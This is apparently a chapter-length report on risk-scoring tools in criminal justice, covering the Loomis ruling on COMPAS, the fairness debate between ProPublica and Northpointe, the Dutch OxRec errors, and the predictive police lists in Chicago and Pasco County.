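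The justices thought the comparison was imperfect, because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, including 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check those answers but could not see how COMPAS weighed them. The justices said he could still dispute the score by pointing to other facts that showed it was wrong.

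The list gave him a chance to contest the data. If a clerk had recorded another man's arrest as his, Loomis could have said so. He could also have argued that the score did not fit him, for instance by bringing evidence of a steady job. But the list may not have covered everything that went into the score. The justices described it as a list of facts about his criminal history, but according to Northpointe's guide, which they also cited, the scores make some use of information about criminal associates and substance abuse. Loomis might never have seen an interviewer's mistake about his friends.

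Even if Loomis could see a mistake in his data, he would have had difficulty showing that it affected his score. Suppose he had proved that he had 11 earlier arrests, not 12. In the invented city, the points for arrests stop at four, so the correction would change nothing. Under another formula, it could move him from high risk to medium. A judge who does not know the formula cannot tell whether the correction matters.

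The bars are also hard to interpret because they show a rank, not a probability. An 8 places a person in the eighth tenth of a comparison population, the norm group. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether that population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. If Northpointe had used a different norm group, Loomis's bars could have been different even if nothing about him had changed.

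The justices knew little more about how COMPAS worked. Justice Abrahamson wrote in a concurrence that they had repeatedly asked both sides about it at oral argument and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, which she called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". The majority also did not weigh the *Mathews* factors, under which the small burden of letting a defence expert examine the formula would have counted in Loomis's favour.

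Glenn Rodríguez's case shows how hard it can be to challenge a COMPAS score without knowing the formula, even when the answers behind it are available. *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (Rebecca Wexler, 2018) describes how Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, was denied parole in 2016 after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found that an evaluator had answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary problems, which he thought was plainly wrong. Because he did not know how much the question counted, he could not show the parole board how the mistake had affected his score. The board released him the next year. The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis needed a list of answers to check, but having one did not get Rodríguez's score corrected.

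Vendors defend secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy a published formula. Wexler replies that courts in commercial lawsuits routinely let the other side's experts see trade secrets under a confidentiality order, and that a criminal defendant deserves at least the same access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the obstacle to assessing COMPAS is legal, since anyone with statistical training could assess the tool if Northpointe let them. The EU's highest court has since limited what companies can withhold as trade secrets, as a later section explains.

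### Group data and gender

Loomis also claimed a right to an individual sentence, and argued that a judge could not base one on what other people had done. The justices accepted most of his premise. Northpointe's guide describes risk assessment as a prediction about groups, and the corrections department concedes that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten.

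The justices wrote that the score would have raised a due process problem if it had decided the sentence. But they thought that a score considered alongside other evidence gives the judge more information and so helps to produce an individualized sentence. This argument depends on judges giving the score no more weight than it deserves, and nobody had told them how much weight that was.

The remaining claim concerned gender. COMPAS treats men and women differently, but the two sides could not agree how, because Northpointe had not disclosed it. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would have raised his score. The State said that it assessed everyone alike and then ranked each person against a norm group of the same sex. Because men reoffend more often than women, ranking Loomis among men would tend to lower his score compared with a ranking against everyone.

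The justices upheld the sentence without settling which account was true. They reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. Wisconsin law required him to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which was hard when neither he nor the judge knew how gender affected the score. He might have done better with an equal protection claim, which he did not make. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law on that ground, despite statistics about young men's drinking. The law had let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21.

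### Warnings for the judge

The ruling allows Wisconsin judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and when setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

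A judge may consider the COMPAS score when deciding whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to send him to prison. These rules are difficult to apply together. For a defendant like Loomis, who faced either probation or prison, deciding that he cannot be supervised safely in the community comes close to deciding that he should go to prison.

The court also required every background report with a COMPAS assessment to warn the judge that:

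- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and users must keep monitoring and updating it;
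- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

The warnings are honest but give a judge little to act on. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about how COMPAS scores minority offenders still does not know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or as an 8. The warnings also give the defendant, who has the strongest reason to test the score, no new way to do so.

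Horne had not seen most of these warnings when he sentenced Loomis. The justices excused this because he had given the score "little or no weight", although he had told Loomis it was a reason for ruling out probation. They relied heavily on his later statement that the score had made no difference.

In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely on" interchangeably. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but that relying on it would violate due process. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case, which would at least have given an appeals court some reasoning to review.

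Each side of the wider debate could cite part of the ruling in its favor. The vendor, now called equivant, announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the use of its product, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the warnings the court required. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* presented the court's limits on the score as rules for later cases. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017.

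### Accuracy and race

When the justices ruled, the evidence on COMPAS was mixed. Researchers often measure such tools by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A 2007 study for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. Another study, in 2010, found an AUC of 0.70 for general reoffending, the level it treated as the conventional standard, but a lower AUC for violence. New York's researchers were satisfied with the tool.

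Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had published *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their figures for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants were:

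| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a high score. Among those who did, white defendants were more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied in July 2016 that the bottom row was the right test. Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates, and if anything a high score slightly understated Black defendants' risk.

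Both sets of figures are correct, and the arithmetic explains why. Let p be a group's base rate, c the share of its reoffenders whom the tool flags, and v the share of its flags that are right. Out of N people, the tool correctly flags cpN. Since those are a share v of all flags, it wrongly flags cpN(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

f = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

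Even if the tool passed Northpointe's test and caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, with v = 61% and c = 63%, its false positive rate would be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the base rate p differs. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, showed soon afterwards that no imperfect tool can pass both sides' tests when base rates differ.

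Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, just as someone has to choose the threshold. The base rates also depend partly on whom the police arrest. No defendant can show any of this from his own file.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicts better than people with no training. They took 1,000 defendants from the Broward data and recruited 400 people online, who each read short descriptions of 50 defendants that included facts such as age, sex and criminal record but not race. The typical participant was right about 63% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant 67%. Rost describes COMPAS in one place as no better than untrained volunteers and in another as marginally better. The study supports the first description if COMPAS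 is compared with the group's vote, and the second if it is compared with one person.

Zhiyuan Lin, Sharad Goel and colleagues questioned Dressel and Farid's comparison of people with software in 2020. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was right, but judges don't get such feedback. When Lin and colleagues removed the feedback, the software did better than the people. Dressel and Farid's study is therefore weak evidence that judges could do without tools.

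Its other result, which bears more directly on secrecy, is that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time, as good as COMPAS. Abrahamson had cited an earlier study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted as well as the whole instrument. If such simple formulas do as well, a court can insist on one that the defendant can read without losing accuracy.

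Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker treated secrecy as the main issue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They argued that ProPublica had made mistaken assumptions about how COMPAS uses age, and that outsiders would keep arguing about its fairness while the formula was secret. They also found people in the Broward data with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores. The low scores could have come from typing errors or from an odd formula working correctly, and an outsider could not tell which. Rudin noted in 2019 that the assessment needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, independently, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error.

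### Whether "not determinative" protects anyone

The Wisconsin ruling depends on the judge actually making the decision. This is hard to check in a single case, because nobody can rerun the hearing without the score. A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool with nine published factors, tested it across many cases in another Wisconsin county.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues, describes a trial in Dane County that assigned cases for 30 months from 2017 to 2019. Staff numbered cases as they came in. In even-numbered cases, the judge at the bail hearing received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the person's criminal history and age, and could follow, change or ignore the recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, the judge received no printout. In every case, the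 judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which judges chose between cash bail and release without cash bail. The judges' choice matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had, so the printout seems to have changed the decision in roughly six cases out of a hundred. They found little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, but there were tentative signs that the printout made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

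A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which the same team published in a journal in 2025, asked whether those changes were improvements. Here too, nobody can observe what defendants would have done if the judge had left them alone. Let D = 1 if the judge requires cash bail, and let Y₀ = 1 if the defendant would offend or miss court without it. The judge's error rate is:

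P(D = 0, Y₀ = 1) + P(D = 1, Y₀ = 0) = P(D = 0, Y₀ = 1) + P(Y₀ = 0) − P(D = 0, Y₀ = 0)

Researchers can observe the first and last terms on the right because they concern people released without bail. They cannot observe P(Y₀ = 0), but because the printout was randomly assigned, this term is the same in both groups and cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. By this method, the printout did not make judges more accurate. Automatically following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, and would have imposed unnecessary bail more often on non-white defendants.

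This supports the claim that judges don't simply obey a score, at least in one county and for one kind of hearing. Whether it applies to sentencing with COMPAS is uncertain. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who follow the tool to different degrees, because how closely they follow it can distort an estimate of its average effect. *Triage Score* (2026) examines the same tool with a further randomised trial and accounts for the text of police affidavits. It notes that "release" in these studies means that the judge required no cash, and the defendant may remain in jail for other reasons.

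The results are less reassuring for defendants. If the score changes about six decisions in a hundred, it matters a great deal to those six people, and none of them can find out that they were affected. Suppose a judge is hesitating between probation and prison, and a high score settles it. The judge can then truthfully list a serious crime and a bad record as factors that independently support prison. *Loomis* requires only that, and not a finding that those factors would have been enough without the score. Horne said that they would have been enough, and Loomis had no way to test it.

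Other research is less reassuring than the Dane County trial. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, review studies in which people often followed a model's advice when it was wrong, and in which an explanation made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. They conclude that laws that rely on human involvement as the main safeguard may fail when the people involved lack the time, training or information to disagree.

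### A duty to test the tool: Ewert v. Canada

Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in the evidence differently in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five tools the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Nobody had established that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, and the service had known of the concern for years.

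A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate, up to date and complete. The court held, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken this duty by continuing to use the tools without checking them. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. Nobody had tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population either, but the court there required only that a warning mention this.

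Ewert won only a declaration that the correctional service had broken the law. The court did not order the service to stop using the tools or to reopen decisions based on them, and it rejected his constitutional claims because he had shown only that the tools might be inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners. Still, the duty to check the tools' accuracy falls on the institution that has the data, which makes more sense than asking a prisoner to carry out a validation study.

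### A public formula with errors in it: OxRec

Dutch probation officers use a revised version of the Static-99, one of the tools in *Ewert*, for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), an investigation of that tool and three others. Its most serious findings concerned OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that uses 13 facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to reoffend within two years. Officers had to complete it for every suspect or offender they advised on, about 43,500 times a year, and they included the result in their reports to prosecutors and courts.

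The inspectors read the program's code and found that it had been wrong since the service introduced it in 2018:

- The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison, so the tool generally understated the risk for prisoners and overstated it for everyone else.
- They had entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 when the published figure was 0.571.
- The service had left out two of the original factors, serious mental illness and migration background, without recalculating the others. The program treated everybody as free of serious mental illness, and gave everybody 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data.

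Those data, from 2001 to 2009, also caused problems. The AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in a Dutch test, and the Dutch service defined 11 of the 13 factors differently. For example, it counted volunteers as employed.

To estimate how often the error changed the risk category, the inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty version and a correct one. For general reoffending, the faulty version put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category, 14% too low and 7% too high. For violent reoffending, it put about 6% in the wrong category. These are shares of possible combinations, not of defendants, so the share of defendants given a wrong category could be higher or lower.

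Unlike the developers of COMPAS, OxRec's developers had published the formula and all the weights, and each probation report gave the percentage and the category. A defence expert with a client's 13 answers could have recalculated the risk and found that it did not match the reported figure. Apparently nobody did in seven years, and the probation officers could not see the weights in their own software. Publishing a formula makes a challenge possible, but someone still needs a reason to suspect an error and the skill to look for it.

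Human review was also a weaker safeguard than it seemed. The software showed officers OxRec's result just before asking for their own judgement, and a training podcast compared their unaided judgement to tossing a coin. Some officers told the inspectors that the tool could tip the balance when they were in doubt. Officers agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, but this proves little by itself, since the Dane County judges agreed with a recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it.

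In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) told parliament that the probation service would pause OxRec from 12 February 2026 and had already corrected the swapped formulas. The state secretary regretted the errors but said it was impossible to establish whether they had changed any advice, let alone any sentence, because the advice rested on human judgement that nobody could reconstruct. That judgement was supposed to protect defendants from a bad score, but it also made it impossible to identify those whom the score had harmed.

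The inspectors also objected that two of the factors, income and a neighbourhood score, were likely stand-ins for ethnic origin. A law professor, Gijs van Dijck, had raised concerns about the neighbourhood score in 2020, but the service dismissed them without testing whether they were justified. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government said that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions and that the service was investigating. The service had maintained that OxRec was not AI, but the inspectorate considers it a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine where ordinary statistics end and AI begins.

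COMPAS has had no comparable inspection. Rost lists it among the tools still in use in 2026, although several American jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools. Each state decides for itself, no national body monitors the tools, and there is no established way to report or investigate an error in a score used at sentencing. Rost thinks forcing vendors to disclose their methods would solve most of the problem. Disclosure would probably need to come with a duty to check the program, though. OxRec's formula was public, but the Dutch errors came to light only when inspectors compared it with the code.

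## Police lists of people predicted to offend: Chicago and Pasco County

Eric Loomis could dispute his COMPAS score through a lawyer, at a hearing and on appeal. Police forces have also scored people who were not before any court, and have sent officers to their homes because of the results. Chicago's police did this from 2012 to 2019. The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, ran a similar programme from 2013 to 2022, according to the *Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in the lawsuit that followed.

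### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

The Chicago Police Department received $3.8 million in federal grants to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning someone who shoots or gets shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model, and the police called the results of the first five the Strategic Subject List.

The first version of Chicago's list predicted only who would be a homicide victim. According to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, it used only two counts, a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them with someone who was later killed, and a second-degree link if police had arrested them with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model added up the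 links from the past five years, giving recent ones more weight, and its risk estimate rose more and more steeply as the total grew. Some people's estimated odds of being killed were thousands of times those of the general public. The evaluators suspected that such figures came more from the shape of the curve than from real danger, and the developers capped the scores at "500+".

Each police district was supposed to get the names of the 20 people with the highest scores, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. An operations centre then changed the selection, using what officers knew about the people on it. The list that went out on 26 March 2013 had 426 names.

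Later versions scored far more people on different facts. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version used eight:

- how often the person had been a shooting victim;
- how often they had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault;
- their age at their latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher;
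- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling;
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon;
- violent incidents that led to arrest;
- drug arrests;
- gang affiliation.

The sixth version, renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into tiers. A press analysis of the scores, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, found that gang membership had added little to the prediction. Having been shot or assaulted predicted future gun violence much better than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession did.

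Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, whatever the arrest was for, even speeding. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. People who had survived a shooting but had never been arrested were not in the database, because the police had no identification number for victims. The ACLU of Illinois objected that the database disproportionately covered people of colour. The Inspector General's staff noted that its make-up matched that of arrests in the city, as one would expect, since it included only people who had been arrested.

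Officers used the scores to help decide who received a "custom notification", a contact meant to connect people at risk with social services. District commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015 officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. Every member of the force could look up anyone's score. Senior staff told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and the prosecutors had all received scores.

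Few of the people scored could have known that they had a score. In the first year, one of the 22 districts sent its commander or a deputy, along with someone from a charity, to tell listed people or their families about the danger they were in. The city later published the scores online without names. Its *Strategic Subject List* page still describes the data, which cover arrests from August 2012 to July 2016. The Inspector General's staff reported no procedure for people to see their scores, correct them or get off the list.

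The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people kept theirs even when four years had passed without another arrest. The records also contained crimes dated after the supposed offender's death. They listed some people as having more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten, which is impossible.

The most serious complaint was about how the models treated arrests. They counted an arrest as proof that the person had committed the crime, even if prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted. People who received a custom notification could then face harsher charges the next time police arrested them. An arrest that ended in acquittal could therefore increase someone's risk of a long sentence.

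Officers often misunderstood what the score meant. About 16% of the people scored in the fifth version were confirmed gang members, but one commander put the share at 95% and an intelligence officer thought it was 100%. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, having never obtained a copy of the algorithm from the university.

### What the first list did

RAND compared the 426 listed people with others who had similar records but were not on the list. This was possible because the operations centre had left out some people with high scores and quiet districts had listed people with lower scores. The comparison pool was 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. Unlisted people counted for more if they closely resembled the listed ones. If q is the estimated chance that someone with a given record would be on the list, an unlisted person with that record got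 the weight q/(1 − q), which is 1 when q is 50% and about 0.11 when q is 10%. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273 people.

Over the next year, listed people were no less likely than the matched comparison group to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate could easily have been much higher or lower, because only nine listed people and five in the comparison group were arrested.

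Homicides citywide fell by about four a month when police introduced the list. The researchers then repeated the analysis as if the list had started in each of the six months before, and found falls at least as large every time, which means homicides were already dropping for other reasons.

The weak result may be poor evidence about prediction, since the police did hardly anything with the list that could have protected anyone. Headquarters gave commanders no specific instructions. At more than two thirds of the 48 management presentations that the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers only to make contact with the people on it. According to the records, officers did so, and people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people who were not on it to have an officer fill in a contact card about them.

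The extra contact did not account for the extra arrests. Police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If the listed people were guilty, this solved some crimes, and Saunders and colleagues allow that it may have improved justice. But the model had selected these people for their predicted risk of being killed. It did not assess whether they were violent, and the only clear change in their lives was more police attention.

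### Points for suspicion in Pasco County

Sheriff Chris Nocco's office scored people with a formula that needed no computer. In CAIR Florida's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), a lawsuit for public records, the Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations attached the office's manual from 2018. To qualify as a possible "prolific offender", a person needed two arrests for certain offences, mostly burglary, car theft and violent crime. Analysts then added up points for the past three years:

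| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime with a firearm, or for homicide, racketeering or human trafficking | 5 |
| Arrest for another violent crime, or for burglary or car theft with a firearm or aggravating circumstances | 4 |
| Arrest for burglary or car theft | 3 |
| Arrest for grand theft, most drug offences and some others | 2 |
| Any other arrest | 1 |
| Suspicion of an offence worth 2 to 5 points, without an arrest | Half the points |

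Missing a court date or violating probation added more. So did appearing in five or more crime reports as a victim, a witness or the person who called the police. Active gang members got an extra 10%.

Suppose deputies have arrested a 16-year-old boy twice for breaking into cars and suspect him of two other break-ins. He gets six points for the arrests and three for the suspicions, so a third of his nine points comes from accusations that nobody has put to him. If an analyst also records him as a gang member, his score rises to 9.9. The office scored children and adults the same way.

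About 1,800 people had enough points to qualify at any time, and analysts put the top 100 on the active list after checking the names. The manual described such a person as "not likely to reform", but elsewhere included the caveat that past behaviour "may or may not predict future behavior".

Deputies had to visit everyone on the list at least once every three months. They had to offer a card with details of local services and warn that the alternative to a law-abiding life was "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". The manual also set a zero-tolerance policy for any crime by a listed person and gave staff instructions for asking prosecutors to charge listed children as adults.

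The visits were often far more frequent than that. McGrory and Bedi's (2020) Tampa Bay Times investigation, *Targeted*, counted almost 1,000 people drawn into the programme over five years. A former deputy described the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." The Center for Health Journalism's reprint, *Targeted, Part One*, reports more than 12,500 checks in dispatch logs since September 2015. Deputies went to the home of one 15-year-old, who already had a probation officer, at least 21 times in about five months. They also looked for him at his mother's workplace and at his gym.

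In its reply to the newspaper, the Pasco Sheriff's Office (2020) said that this boy was on a separate list of criminal networks, had been arrested for burglary and was an active gang member. It would not share its evidence of gang membership because, it said, that was "active criminal intelligence". The boy could deny belonging to a gang, but he could not respond to evidence he had not seen.

Some families also paid fines or lost their homes. Deputies looked for overgrown grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets at listed people's addresses, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff. Its lawyers found an email in which a deputy described the aim as making people "move away or go to prison". In a performance review, a colleague boasted of helping to evict people from thirteen addresses. Robert Jones, whose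 teenage son was on the list, told FOX 13 that deputies had come to his home hundreds of times in a year and had arrested him six times, once over his grass (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). The family eventually moved to another county, Criminal Legal News reported (*Futuristic Crime Predictor Targets Monitors People Across Florida County*).

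A second programme scored schoolchildren to identify those who might become offenders, using records from the school district and the state's child welfare agency. The scores took into account a child's grades, attendance and school discipline, and whether the child had been a victim of crime, run away, or suffered physical or sexual abuse. Some later accounts, including EFF's *Predictive Policing*, describe the two programmes as one, but only the children's list used grades.

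The Pasco County sheriff's list had 420 children on it, and neither they nor their parents could find out that they were listed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida sheriff keeps 'secret list' of potentially criminal students*. The schools superintendent and two head teachers did not know the list existed. Officers stationed in schools were to arrange support for these children and plan home visits to those at greatest risk. Many of the ten specialists interviewed for *Targeted* (Bedi and McGrory, 2020) called the list a clear misuse of confidential records. The U.S. Justice Department later settled with the school district over its treatment of disabled students, but the agreement did not directly address the sheriff's programme (SPLC, *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*).

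### Taylor v. Nocco

Jones, two other parents of listed people and Dalanea Taylor, who had been on the list herself, sued the sheriff in federal court in March 2021. In their *Complaint* (2021) they argued that the government cannot punish people, or their friends and families, for crimes they have not committed. They relied on three parts of the Constitution:

- the Fourth Amendment, which protects homes from unreasonable searches;
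- the First Amendment, which protects family relationships as a form of association;
- the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection.

The judge dismissed the equal protection claim first, in March 2022, because people on the list were not a group the law specially protects and because there is no fundamental right "to be free from arrest", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. For the other claims, the plaintiffs had to show that the sheriff's own policies had caused the violations, which the sheriff disputed in *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims*. Meanwhile, his office told the court that it had stopped keeping the list and making the repeated visits, as the Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Tampa Area Sheriff Drops Controversial Intelligence Program* reported.

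The judge then ruled that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, meaning that deputies could have followed them lawfully. A trial was to decide whether deputies had violated these four people's rights in practice, but the two sides settled in December 2024, just before it was due to start.

The Fourth Amendment lets police walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the sheriff accepted that deputies' checks had gone beyond this, "including visits at night", and that they had "directly and substantially interfered" with family relationships and interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty. He promised not to return to a substantially similar programme, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement. The plaintiffs received $105,000 in total and paid their own legal costs.

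Wilson presents this as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution in three ways. The text only partly supports that, because the sheriff also "denies liability" in it and both sides called it a compromise of disputed claims. No court ruled that the visits were unlawful.

The settlement also leaves open what procedure people on the list were due. The plaintiffs won protection from the visits, but the sheriff never had to say whether he owed them notice of their scores or a chance to respond. A trial might have led the judge to weigh the *Mathews* factors.

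### What a listed person could challenge

Of the five things a person can contest about a score, people in Pasco County could effectively contest only the last, and only by going to court. People in Chicago could effectively contest none of them.

| | Chicago | Pasco County |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Closed: no access to the entries | Closed: no access to the suspicions that earned points |
| The model | Closed: the university held the algorithm | Rules written down, but nobody to hear an objection |
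| Whether it fits the person | Left to police discretion | Left to the analysts |
| The threshold | Set by police | Always the top 100 |
| The use of prediction | The police ended it themselves | Open through a lawsuit |

People on Pasco's list at least knew they were on it, because deputies told them at the door. By 2021 the office also had a notification letter. Neither the visits nor the letter gave them a way to object. When CAIR Florida asked for the scores and demographic details with the names removed, the office refused, claiming the information was active intelligence, although it had already given the newspaper about 1,000 names.

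The analysts did make one kind of correction themselves. The sheriff's office explained that they could, for example, drop a child from the list if the child's several arrests all came from one incident. The man in the invented city would make the same argument about his three arrests at a single protest, but in Pasco County he would have had to rely on an analyst noticing.

The office said that a person who stopped offending could be off the list within 90 days, though the three-year scoring period might keep some people on it for longer. CAIR Florida said people stayed in the programme for at least two years. Nobody outside the office could determine how long a particular person would stay on the list.

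A list of the top 100 would still have 100 people on it if crime in the county halved and everyone's score halved too. Someone leaves the list only when another person's score passes his. A person can argue that five points is too low a threshold for "high risk", but a ranking is harder to challenge because it doesn't show how dangerous anyone is.

### The argument for lists

Serious violence is concentrated. In the year after Chicago's first list came out, the city had 405 homicides. About 0.4% of the 17,754 people with a link to an earlier victim were killed, compared with 0.003% of residents who had no criminal record, so their risk was more than a hundred times as high. A city that knows this has good reason to offer those people help.

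There is also some evidence that a careful approach works. In focused deterrence, police and others speak directly to the few people at highest risk, warn them about the consequences of further violence and offer help. Saunders and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Anthony Braga and David Weisburd that found such programmes promising. The Pasco sheriff's manual named focused deterrence as the theory behind its checks. The Chicago model's predictions also improved. By its developers' figures, 29% of the top 400 people on a later list were involved in gun violence within 18 months, compared with 7.5% in the invented city.

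Braga and Weisburd's review gives limited support to lists of people predicted to offend. Its programmes chose people through the knowledge of police and community members, without a statistical model, and nearly all the studies measured crime in an area without following the people who got the warnings. In Chicago, only 16% of that year's homicide victims had a link to an earlier victim, and three were on the list. Most of the others were among the roughly 855,000 people with a criminal record but no such link, far too many to visit. Even if 29% of the predictions on a list of 400 people were right, 284 would be wrong.

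In Pasco County the sheriff's office pointed to a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019. By its own account, it drew up the first list of prolific offenders around October 2015, so the list cannot explain the first four years of the fall. The Tampa Bay Times found that the drop matched the trend across the Tampa Bay area. In *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, published by the newspaper, the sheriff answered that neighbouring forces used the same philosophy. If so, there is no untreated area nearby to compare Pasco with. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose work on crime prevention the sheriff's policies cited, called the programme one of the worst combinations of "junk sciences and bad policing" he had seen in his career.

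The harm from false positives depends on what is done to the people on the list. If a city offers 400 people a job or a move to a safer neighbourhood, the 284 who did not need it lose nothing, but sending deputies to their doors at night harms 284 families. Both programmes used one list for both help and enforcement. Pasco's deputies handed out cards for social services while looking for grounds to make an arrest. Chicago's police were supposed to help likely victims, but the database left out victims with no arrest record. Offering the help through a clinic or a charity, with no police access to the names, would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the objection.

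### After the lists

Neither programme has returned in its old form. Chicago's police kept the custom notifications, using referrals from other sources, and said in 2019 that they might use data to predict violence again. Pasco's sheriff is bound by the settlement. Other forces do milder versions. In 2020 the sheriff's office in neighbouring Hillsborough County told the Tampa Bay Times that it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them.

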